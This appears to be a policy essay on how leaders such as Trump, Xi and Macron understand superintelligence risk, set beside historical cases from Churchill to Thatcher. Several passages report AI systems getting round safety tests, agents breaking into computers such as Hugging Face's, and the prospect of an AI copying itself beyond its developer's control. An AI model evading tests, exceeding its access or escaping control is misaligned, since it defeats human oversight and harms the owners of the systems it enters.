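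Alongside the insults, Trump argued that existing powers are enough and that new limits would help China. But he did not address the danger Amodei had described, that AI agents could do things nobody told them to do. He wrote instead that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad things. A president can prosecute a company after its agents break into a computer, but the threat of prosecution doesn't give the company a reliable way to train agents not to do it.

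A week later, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway led a group of governments in publishing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories noted that AI systems had recently got round safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

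They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

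The leaders cited warnings that AI might develop too fast for anyone to manage the risks, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They also demanded mandatory testing from companies, although only governments can make it mandatory, and they did not promise to pass laws requiring it.

The Finnish president's office lists 22 signatories to the call, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, counted 22 countries in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Counting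 names would overstate the number of countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and the Commission is not a country. The call also remained open to new signatories.

On 22 September, according to Aguirre's institute, President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed the UN General Assembly for stronger controls on AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Trump also proposed a new name for AI.

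Two days later Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a three-day summit. Xi spoke about keeping AI under human control, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

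The channel could help in a real crisis if officials on both sides answer it and are willing to share what they know. Players in RAND's rogue-AI game wanted something like it. But it does not limit what either country may build. Trump also compared fears about AI to hoaxes, which suggests that his view of the danger had not changed much.

### The White House lunch and the task force

On 29 September, Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies for lunch at the White House and announced that they had signed an accord to police themselves. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the voluntary accord would include internal and external reviews of the technology. Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils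 ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explained that the legal definition stayed the same, although Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. The only consultation mentioned in the order was an online poll of Trump's followers, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Trump posted two pages with his signature and those of six technology leaders, including Amodei, whom he had attacked 15 days earlier.

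The new name makes it harder to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense. An American official who writes that "super intelligence" needs safeguards may now mean a chatbot, a face-recognition camera or a system that nobody has built yet. According to the White House, Xi agreed to use the term too.

*Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Politico report that described the order as an attempt to rebrand AI amid calls to rein it in. The timing supports this, but Trump had complained about the word "artificial" in a speech in July 2025, long before Amodei's essay, so he may simply dislike the word.

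On 4 October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. In his announcement, Trump said many people considered the technology "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet" (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, Fortune, 2026). *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reported that the task force's charter calls for plans to deal with AI-enabled threats to society while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Clayton rejected a coordinated slowdown and told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

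By mid-October the task force was telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This was stricter than the posts of 14 September, in which Trump treated the whole subject as an attack on American industry.

### The Paris declaration

Macron held his own meeting in Paris on 9 November. About 50 people took part in person or online, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists his priorities as independent public assessment of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

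The resulting declaration, which Macron's office published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), is much more detailed than the September call. Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including "loss of control". They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results and to share information about serious incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

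Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to have a means of shutting down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". The mention of internal use covers the period before release, which the MONITOR Act would miss. The September call asked only for testing before deployment. But the words "within their control" leave out the worst case, in which an AI has copied itself to computers that the developer doesn't run. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration sets no penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

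Canada published the text quickly, and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named only six states. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) named nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. In the Dutch and French versions, the signatories say they urgently need results on verification, a word missing from the same sentence in the Canadian version. This difference matters because any stronger agreement would depend on verification.

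The governments' own lists show how little the two groups of signatories overlap:

| Signed | States |
|---|---|
| Both documents | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Only the September call | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
| Only the Paris declaration, by 10 November | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
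| Neither | The United States, China, India and most other countries |

The Dutch list also names nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI are missing, although their leaders' signatures were on the pages that Trump posted in September. The list doesn't explain why they are absent, but they may have preferred to make a promise to an American president, or disliked something in the text.

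Macron followed this on 2 December with a different appeal, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (Élysée, 2026), about leadership and competitiveness. The same day, his office announced a public-private initiative for European research into "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that Europe would control.

### Three explanations of Trump's policy

Trump may not understand the risk from superintelligence. He may understand it and think losing to China would be worse. Or he may be following political and economic incentives, whatever he believes about the risk. We would expect him to act differently under each explanation, so his record can help distinguish them.

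If Trump doesn't understand the risk, he should describe it wrongly in his own words, and a good briefing might change his policy. His posts are useful evidence because they read as though no official had edited them. In his posts of 14 September, he describes the danger as coming from people with bad intentions, whom a clever president can stop. In February 2024 he called AI perhaps "the most dangerous thing out there", but his example was a fake video of himself endorsing a product. He has said much more about AI's power than about its dangers. He looks a lot like the half-informed leader described earlier, who has learnt what AI could do for a country but not why its developers might fail to control it.

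However, the post is weak evidence of what Trump understands, because he wrote it to attack a critic and may have left out the control problem to avoid helping Amodei's case. His government has also taken several steps to address the danger, such as testing models before release and asking companies to report incidents. These steps suggest that some of his officials understand the risk and take it seriously, but they are not much evidence of what Trump himself could explain.

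If Trump understands the risk but fears China more, we would expect him to sometimes admit that the risk exists, take precautions that don't slow American companies down, and protect the American lead. There is some support for the first two. The June order mentioned new security concerns, and testing, incident reports and a channel to Beijing all make AI somewhat safer without slowing it much. Clayton and Vance have both cited the fear of falling behind as a reason not to slow down, and Vance did so after reading a detailed account of how things could go wrong.

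Trump's handling of the US lead in AI fits less well with the view that whoever wins AI wins everything. In December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are among its more powerful, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A president who held that view would have to be very sure that the sales didn't help China catch up. Trump might accept the argument of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that selling chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But someone who put the race above everything else would probably not sell them for a share of the revenue.

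Trump's claim that America leads "by a lot" is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Amodei argues that a big lead makes it easier to slow down, but Trump offered the lead as a reason to carry on at full speed. He could still believe that China would catch up quickly, or that a slowdown would be hard to end once it began, but he hasn't said either in public.

If Trump is following incentives, we would expect him to choose measures that please voters without burdening the companies much, and to act when public pressure is high. His actions in the autumn fit this well. AI had become an issue in the midterm elections of 3 November. Within three weeks of calling the warnings a conspiracy, Trump had produced an accord, a new name and a task force, none of which limits what a company may build. His phrase about the golden goose suggests he had the economy in mind. There are financial connections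 too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the pages Trump posted, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a group supporting Trump. The task force's outside advisers include the venture capitalist David Sacks.

A weakness of this explanation is that it could account for almost anything. If Trump had backed a strict law, an observer could have said he was following worried voters. The industry was also divided. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all supported a slowdown, so a president who only wanted to please AI companies could have agreed with them and taken the credit.

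Incentives best explain the timing and mildness of Trump's measures, while rivalry with China best explains what his advisers say and probably what some of them believe. Neither explanation rules out a lack of understanding. Trump's recorded statements show that he knows about the warnings, but none of those discussed here shows that he could explain why a well-meaning company might lose control of its AI, and his policy might be the same even if he could.

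There may also be no single explanation. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that the task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". A policy that comes out of such a dispute may not match what any of the participants believes.

The task force's report, due in early 2027, should provide better evidence. A government that had weighed the danger against the risk of losing to China should be able to say what would change its mind, such as proof that AI could do AI research alone or that China would accept inspections. If the report contains no such condition and its recommendations place no burden on the companies, the explanation based on incentives will look stronger. If it discusses only criminals and foreign enemies, that would suggest that its authors, at least, had missed the control problem or decided to avoid it.

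### What China's leaders believe

Xi is China's president and leads its Communist Party, while the premier, Li Qiang, formally heads the government. Outsiders know much less about either man's views than about Trump's. Xi doesn't argue with critics on social media, and the party publishes only summaries of its leaders' meetings.

Xi's remarks in Washington continued a theme from earlier Chinese statements. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, says that AI should always remain under human control. In November 2024, he and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for systems to warn of dangers early and respond to emergencies. He also told officials to concentrate on practical applications.

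Chinese leaders' statements about AI are difficult to translate. The word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a promise of "AI *anquan*" may be about rogue AI, foreign hackers or political dissent. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which some readers took to mean AGI but which can also mean general-purpose AI, such as the chatbots that had just become popular. Depending on the translation, an American official could cite the statement as evidence that China is racing to AGI or that it wants more useful office software.

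Specialists disagree as well. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described growing concern about extreme risks among prominent Chinese scientists and policy advisers, and signs of it in official documents. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in 2025 that China was pursuing AGI by routes that Americans tend to overlook, including AI that learns by acting in the physical world. However, the national "AI Plus" plan that the Chinese government published in August 2025 was mostly about getting factories, hospitals and public services to use AI.

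All three could be right, since a large state can pay for AGI research in one city, worry about it in another and care most about productivity. But these sources mainly show what scientists, local governments and ministries are doing. Inferring what Xi believes from this requires guessing how much of their work reaches him and what he makes of it.

The explanations proposed for Trump may also apply to Xi. His officials, at least, probably know something about the subject, because a safety framework published under China's internet regulator in 2024 discussed the possibility of AI escaping human control. Xi may only have read out a phrase that they wrote. He has repeated it over several years, which shows that the party considers it important, but not that he could explain how training can go wrong.

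Xi may instead understand the risk and judge that falling behind the United States would be worse. This would fit a policy of building AI as fast as possible while setting up emergency plans and a channel to Washington. But a leader who saw AI mainly as a useful industrial technology would probably do the same things, since factories need reliable software and a cyber incident could start a war.

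Xi also has political reasons to call for human control of AI. The Communist Party wants to control every powerful institution in China, so "controllable" AI may mean AI that obeys the party. Calling for human control also makes China look responsible, and Xi gives up little by doing so as long as American companies are ahead. In July 2025, Li proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, which would give China more say over the rules. China did not join the September call, although the call's demand for human control closely resembles China's own language. If Xi wanted only good publicity, he would have had reason to join, but China may not have wanted to commit to independent testing or to a text that others had written.

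The evidence cannot show which of these explanations is right. A much better test would be whether China restricts its own companies when it has something to lose by doing so, for example by stopping a leading laboratory from letting AI run its research just as the laboratory is catching up with OpenAI. Even if China did this, outsiders might not find out.

### Why the other leaders signed

Leaders who signed the September call or the Paris declaration may have understood the danger, followed public opinion or wanted influence over technology that mostly belongs to American companies.

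Whoever drafted the Paris declaration understood that danger can arise during training and internal use, and that people can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The text mentions misalignment as well as misuse. But officials usually draft such declarations, and this one had to suit both governments and companies. Stubb or Macron may understand every line, or may have approved it after a short summary. A leader's signature on such a text is better evidence of the advisers' understanding than of the leader's. The same was true of the British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement.

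Leaders could have been responding to public opinion or to the evidence when they acted in September, soon after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Amodei had called for a slowdown. Signing was an easy way to appear concerned, because neither document obliges a government to spend much money or upset its voters. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know whether leaders signed more readily in countries where voters were more worried. Kazakhstan and Bahrain don't fit that pattern well, because their leaders have little to fear from elections.

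The desire for influence is easier to see. None of the 20 countries behind the September call is home to the companies with the most capable models. Their leaders asked for an international institution, access to trusted evaluations, and a smaller gap between countries in how much they benefit from AI. All of these would give their governments more influence over AI. The requests may still be sincere, because a country that can be harmed by someone else's AI has a good safety reason to want a say in it.

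France is the clearest case of mixed motives. Macron did not join a call led by Finland and Norway, then produced a similar but more detailed document with Paris in its name. Less than a month later he was promoting European technological leadership, and at the 2025 summit he had announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. He may believe that Europe can make AI safe only if it has strong companies of its own, much as Amodei believes this about the United States. Talking about safety may also help him attract attention and investment. Both could be true, and his speeches are consistent with either.

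Andy Burnham's position is similar. Britain did not sign in September, although he said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. It signed in November, but his government has refused to support a ban on superintelligence. A leader who hopes to get Washington and Beijing to agree has a reason to avoid positions that either would reject, so Burnham's caution is little evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

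The signatories' other actions may be more informative. G20 members, several of whom signed the September call, have endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American-backed framework that favours light regulation and advises governments against creating new regulatory agencies. A government can support a new international body and oppose a new national one without contradicting itself, but it would then have to explain who will enforce the safety rules at home.

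A few of these governments could put real pressure on AI companies. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The September call doesn't mention chips. Dutch leaders may think using this power would be reckless, or that Washington would punish them for it. But an offer to accept limits on ASML's sales as part of an agreement on superintelligence would be much stronger evidence of the Dutch government's concern than either signature.

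## Earlier leaders facing dangerous technologies

Trump's and Xi's private papers won't be open to historians for many years, if ever. For earlier leaders, historians have diaries, memos and minutes, so they can sometimes see what leaders learnt, when, and whether their decisions changed afterwards. The record is fullest for nuclear weapons.

### Churchill and Bohr

No leader was better prepared for nuclear weapons than Winston Churchill, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*. He had written about them in popular articles since 1927, and in 1933 he chaired a lecture on the latest nuclear physics. He was also the first national leader whose scientists told him that a bomb was possible.

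In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to warn Winston Churchill that building the bomb without telling the Soviet Union would probably lead to an arms race. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, found in British archives that senior officials had planned Bohr's approach, although popular accounts treat him as a lone idealist. In March, Sir John Anderson, who ran the British atomic project and had once researched the chemistry of uranium, told Churchill that the world had to choose between international control and an arms race. He asked Churchill to brief the War Cabinet and the military chiefs. Churchill refused, writing "What can they do about it?" in the margin. After their memos failed to persuade Churchill, Anderson and his colleagues hoped that Bohr's fame would.

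Bohr and Churchill met on 16 May for half an hour. Because Bohr spoke in a vague whisper, one of his supporters had insisted that he prepare a short summary. Churchill kept interrupting to talk to his science adviser about other things. According to *Politics or physics?* (DeGroot, 2013), he asked whether Bohr was talking about politics or physics. When Bohr offered to write to him, Churchill said he would be honoured to get a letter, "but not about politics". Bohr still wrote to him, and in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944) he described the project's progress and then warned about its effect on relations between countries.

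President Franklin Roosevelt seemed sympathetic when Bohr met him in August 1944. But in September he and Churchill rejected an international agreement on the bomb and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944).

Historians disagree about Churchill's reasons. Britain's official historians thought the country was too weak to influence American decisions about the bomb, so it didn't try. Others think Churchill wanted the weapon as a threat against the Soviet Union. Hymans argues that he hadn't grasped that it was more than a bigger explosive. When Churchill approved the British project in 1941, he wrote that he was "quite content with the existing explosives". In 1945 he took almost three weeks to answer a question about Britain's consent to bombing Japan. On 22 July, three weeks after initialling that consent, he read the full report of the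 first atomic test and immediately began saying that the bomb would transform world politics.

If Hymans is right, Churchill still didn't understand the bomb's consequences in 1944, though he had predicted the weapon in the 1920s. Understanding them didn't make him cautious at first. At Potsdam he told the head of the British Army that the West could now threaten to "blot out Moscow" and a list of other Soviet cities. But after reading about the hydrogen bomb's destructive power in February 1954, he spent his last months in office urging the American and Soviet leaders to meet and reduce the danger. Learning how powerful the bomb was made him more aggressive when only the West had it, and more careful once the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too.

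Churchill may also have been right to reject Bohr's idea, however well he understood it. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, told the Truman Library that in 1948 he asked Bohr how likely the Soviet Union was to accept his proposal for an "open world". Bohr replied, "There isn't a chance in the world." Soviet agreement may have been more likely in 1944, when the two sides were still allies, but nobody sought it then.

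### Truman and the atomic bomb

Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945 knowing almost nothing about the atomic bomb. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, mentioned it soon afterwards but didn't press it because Truman was so busy. On 24 April Stimson wrote to ask for a meeting about "a highly secret matter" (*Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, 1945), and they met the next day.

Stimson brought to the meeting with Truman General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and a 23-page report by Groves on everything from the physics to the supply of uranium. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), Groves predicted that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT and should be decisive in winning the war. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that the meeting lasted 45 minutes at most. Truman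 kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Stimson had also written a three-page paper about the longer term, *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945), in which he warned that one bomb could destroy a city and that America would not always be the only country with the weapon. He feared that it might eventually destroy modern civilisation.

In the conventional account, Truman weighed invading Japan against using the bomb. Gar Alperovitz argued in the 1960s that the wish to intimidate the Soviet Union mattered at least as much. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Most Awful Responsibility and American Experience Bombshell* (2026) contrasts both accounts with Wellerstein's, in which Truman never made such a decision because the people running the project assumed they would use the bomb.

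Wellerstein thinks Truman made one real choice, to support Stimson in sparing Kyoto, and that he misunderstood it. Truman wrote in his diary on 25 July that the target would be "a purely military one". According to the Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein believes Truman thought he was choosing a military base over a city, and learnt the truth about Hiroshima only on 8 August, two days after the attack. Truman probably didn't expect a second bomb so soon. A telegram he had seen listed the first bomb "of tested type" for 6 August and the second of that type for about 24 August, but the Hiroshima bomb was of a different, untested type, so the army had two bombs ready in early August.

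The second bomb hit Nagasaki on 9 August. The next day Truman told his cabinet he had ordered a stop to atomic bombing because he couldn't bear to kill "all those kids". If Wellerstein's account is correct, this is an unusually clear example of a leader changing a decision because he learned a fact. But Japan made its first offer to surrender the same day, which gave Truman another good reason to wait. Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read the diary differently. A president who knew the target was a city might still have called it military, to comfort himself or to look better later.

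Truman's recollections don't settle the question. In December 1945 he described the bombing as the most terrible decision anyone ever had to make, but in his memoirs, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editor's Note*, he said he regarded the bomb as a military weapon and never had any doubts. Better understanding might not have saved Hiroshima, since Stimson understood the danger to civilisation better than almost anyone in the government and still supported using the bomb.

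### The hydrogen bomb

Truman apparently first heard about the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", in early October 1949, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. He had just announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and some American scientists and politicians wanted a crash programme to stay ahead.

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of building it within five years at better than even and warned that its power had no natural limit. All eight members present opposed such an effort. Six thought the United States should never build the bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They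 noted that any country breaking the pledge would eventually have to test its bomb, and that others could probably detect the explosion without inspectors.

Three of the five commissioners also opposed the Super. Truman knew roughly what it could do, because the commissioners told him it could obliterate 100 or more square miles (*U.S. State Department's Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*). He asked for advice from Dean Acheson, the secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence; and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Before they reported, he told Acheson that a paper from the military chiefs in favour of the bomb "made good sense".

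They brought Truman their recommendation on 31 January 1950. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, described the meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982. It lasted seven minutes. Truman didn't read the supporting analysis, and he cut Lilienthal short when Lilienthal began to express his regrets. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

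Truman seems to have made this enormous decision without understanding it. Acheson, who was better informed, had reached the same conclusion. He had talked at length to Oppenheimer, Lilienthal and James Conant, another of the scientists, but they hadn't persuaded him. None of them could give a solid reason why Stalin would hold back if America did. The scientists also doubted that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within a decade, but it tested one in less than four years. Bundy believed that Truman made the right decision on the evidence he had.

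Bundy's criticism is that nobody gave Truman a better option. Fermi and Rabi's idea could have become a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, and each side could have checked from a distance that the other was complying. There is no evidence that even Acheson studied it. If Truman had asked how America would know whether the Russians were building the bomb, he might have discovered that a ban was possible. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted one. He argued that a president's duty in nuclear matters is "to understand for himself", because officials rarely analyse such questions more deeply than the president demands.

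Secrecy made this harder. George Kennan, the State Department's senior planner, didn't know how many atomic bombs his own country had. According to Columbia News, *Super Bomb*, by Ken Young and Warner Schilling, traces the dispute to the separate interests of the commission, the laboratories, the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress and the White House. Politics also limited Truman. The physicist Herbert York later calculated that America could have waited for the first Soviet test and still caught up. Bundy found this convincing as engineering, but thought any president who waited would have suffered terribly for it politically.

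Historians may too often tell the appealing story of a wise scientist ignored by an ignorant leader. Wellerstein told AIP that historians of science are biased towards putting scientists at the centre.

### Reagan in 1983

On 10 October 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". On 18 November he wrote that a briefing by his defence secretary and top general on America's nuclear war plan was "a most sobering experience". In the same entry he wrote that Soviet leaders were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no intention of attacking. Between the film and that entry, NATO had rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union had put some of its aircraft on alert.

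Reagan gave a much more conciliatory speech in January 1984. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the events of autumn 1983 had changed his policy, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The timing fits the film and the briefing quite well, but it fits the exercise less well because British intelligence did not pass on its best evidence of Soviet fear until 1984. That evidence may have strengthened Reagan's new view, but it can't have prompted the diary entry. Historians also disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. A secret American review in 1990 treated the danger as serious, but the historian Simon Miles has argued that there was no real war scare.

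Reagan had other reasons to soften his tone. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and in March 1983 he had proposed a missile defence system to make them obsolete. His secretary of state, George Shultz, wanted talks. An election was coming, and after three years of military spending Reagan felt able to negotiate from strength. He already knew the basic facts about nuclear war, having watched a 1982 exercise in which simulated Soviet missiles wiped out the United States. His recognition in the diary that the Soviets were afraid seems newer.

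In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Reagan's change of mind probably helped, but he also needed a Soviet leader willing to make a deal.

### Johnson and Covid-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry obtained the private diary of Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. In it, he described Boris Johnson, the prime minister, as "bamboozled" by scientific models and said he struggled with graphs and with the difference between absolute and relative risk. Johnson would grasp an idea in one meeting and lose it by the next. Vallance wrote the diary late at night to clear his head, so it probably shows him at his most exasperated. He told the Inquiry that Johnson had stopped studying science at 15 and needed repeated explanations. He also recalled a call where one European adviser said their country's leader couldn't understand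 exponential growth, and all the other advisers laughed because they had the same problem with their own leaders.

In November 2025 the Inquiry concluded that Britain had done "too little, too late". It called February 2020 a lost month and criticised the chaotic culture around Johnson. It cited a modelling estimate that a lockdown on 16 March, a week before the actual one, would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000. That estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved without a lockdown. Johnson called the report incoherent.

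Johnson's trouble with graphs can't explain much of the delay in March. His scientific advisers did not recommend a full lockdown until the middle of the month, when they realised the virus had spread further than they had thought. Officials had also assured him that the country was well prepared. The Inquiry also criticised the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland for acting too late, though their leaders had the same data and did not share Johnson's weaknesses. Still, a prime minister who understood exponential growth might have asked in February how many days the country had left. The Inquiry thought Johnson should have treated the outbreak as an emergency much sooner.

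By autumn the advice was clear. On 21 September the government's scientific advisers put a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown at the top of their list of measures to consider immediately. Johnson, who had already lived through one wave and nearly died of the disease, chose weaker measures and announced a second national lockdown only on 31 October. He was worried about the economy and faced strong opposition within his party to another lockdown. Politics explains this delay better than bad advice does, although a poor grasp of the numbers may have made it easier to hope that milder measures would work.

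### Thatcher and the ozone layer

Margaret Thatcher had a chemistry degree from Oxford and worked as an industrial chemist before she entered politics. In September 1988 she warned the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, about the hole in the ozone layer, which British scientists had reported in 1985. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in fridges and spray cans, were destroying ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Her government hosted a conference on the problem in London in March 1989. At another meeting there in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000.

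Thatcher could follow the chemistry herself and enjoyed questioning scientists about it. This probably helped her accept the evidence quickly and speak about it with authority. Sir Crispin Tickell, a diplomat who had written a book on climate, encouraged her to take up environmental problems.

But Thatcher was already a trained chemist when her government, until 1987, was among those in Europe that resisted deep cuts in CFCs, so her training can't by itself explain the change. The evidence had improved, because measurements in 1987 tied the ozone hole firmly to chlorine from CFCs. The commercial situation had also changed, with DuPont, the largest producer, announcing in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Britain's producer, ICI, was developing substitutes, and a worldwide ban would create a market for them. The United States and West Germany were also pressing for stronger action.

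Ronald Reagan had no scientific training, and one of his cabinet secretaries reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to restricting CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Yet Reagan backed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of CFCs. His economic advisers had calculated that the benefit of preventing skin-cancer deaths would far exceed the cost. He and Margaret Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, ended up supporting much the same policy once the evidence was strong and industry could accept it.

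### Was understanding necessary?

| Leader and date | Own understanding | Advice | Incentives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churchill, 1944 | Foresaw the bomb but probably not its political effects | Consider international control | Keep the project between Britain and the United States | Refused to consider it |
| Truman, 1945 | May have thought Hiroshima was a military base | Use the bomb | End the war | Two bombings, then a halt |
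| Truman, 1950 | Knew the Super's power but didn't read the analysis | Scientists against, military in favour | Fear of the Soviet Union and of Congress | Approved the work |
| Reagan, 1983–84 | Came to see that Soviet leaders were afraid | Divided | An election and a stronger military | Softer policy, and a treaty in 1987 |
| Johnson, 2020 | Struggled with statistics | Unclear until mid-March, clear in September | The economy and his party | Two late lockdowns |
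| Thatcher, 1988–90 | Understood the chemistry | Increasingly clear | Industry was developing substitutes | Backed a phase-out |

Leaders don't need to understand the science themselves, since Reagan managed without it on ozone, but someone they trust does. Scientific knowledge isn't enough either, as Thatcher's first eight years in office show. Stimson saw the danger of the atomic bomb clearly and still wanted to use it.

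Understanding seems to matter most when a leader has to notice a missing option or judge how much time is left. Truman could have asked for an alternative to racing or falling behind, and Johnson could have asked in February how fast cases were doubling. Both leaders needed to ask a good question more than they needed to know the answer. Asking might not have improved the outcome in either case, because Stalin might have refused a test ban and Johnson might have ignored the answer.

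Six cases are also too few to support a general rule, and the sample is biased because historians study famous decisions, most of which involve a disaster or a narrow escape. If a leader understood a danger early and quietly prevented it, few people would have heard of it.

### Where superintelligence is different

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) draw lessons about AI from early efforts to control nuclear weapons, and warn that cooperation may be risky and face many obstacles. The comparison is useful for that purpose, but it fails in several respects.

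Truman's government owned the atomic bomb, so he could stop the bombing with an order. Private companies are developing the most capable AI, and a president who wanted to stop them might need a new law or have to defend an order in court. Truman's scientific advisers also had no shares in a company that would sell the hydrogen bomb, whereas much of what today's leaders hear about AI comes from people who would gain or lose a fortune from those leaders' decisions. The ozone case is closer, because private firms also made CFCs. But DuPont and ICI could replace CFCs with other products, and a company trying to build superintelligence has no obvious safe substitute to sell.

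AI is also moving faster. Scientists first warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments took 13 years to agree on the Montreal Protocol. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb about four months after first hearing of it, but nobody knew how to build one until 1951. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. Covid-19 is the best comparison for this speed, and it is discouraging because many leaders had trouble with exponential growth even when their advisers charted it for them.

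The biggest difference with superintelligence is that experts have no agreed theory of the hazard. Oppenheimer's committee disagreed about policy but agreed about what a hydrogen bomb would do, and could estimate the area it would destroy. By 1988 atmospheric chemists could explain how chlorine destroys ozone and use aircraft to measure the damage. No one can calculate the chance that a superintelligence would escape human control, and well-informed researchers disagree about whether it is large or tiny. An adviser could have corrected Truman's mistake about Hiroshima in one sentence, but no adviser can do that for a president who is wrong about whether superintelligence will be safe.

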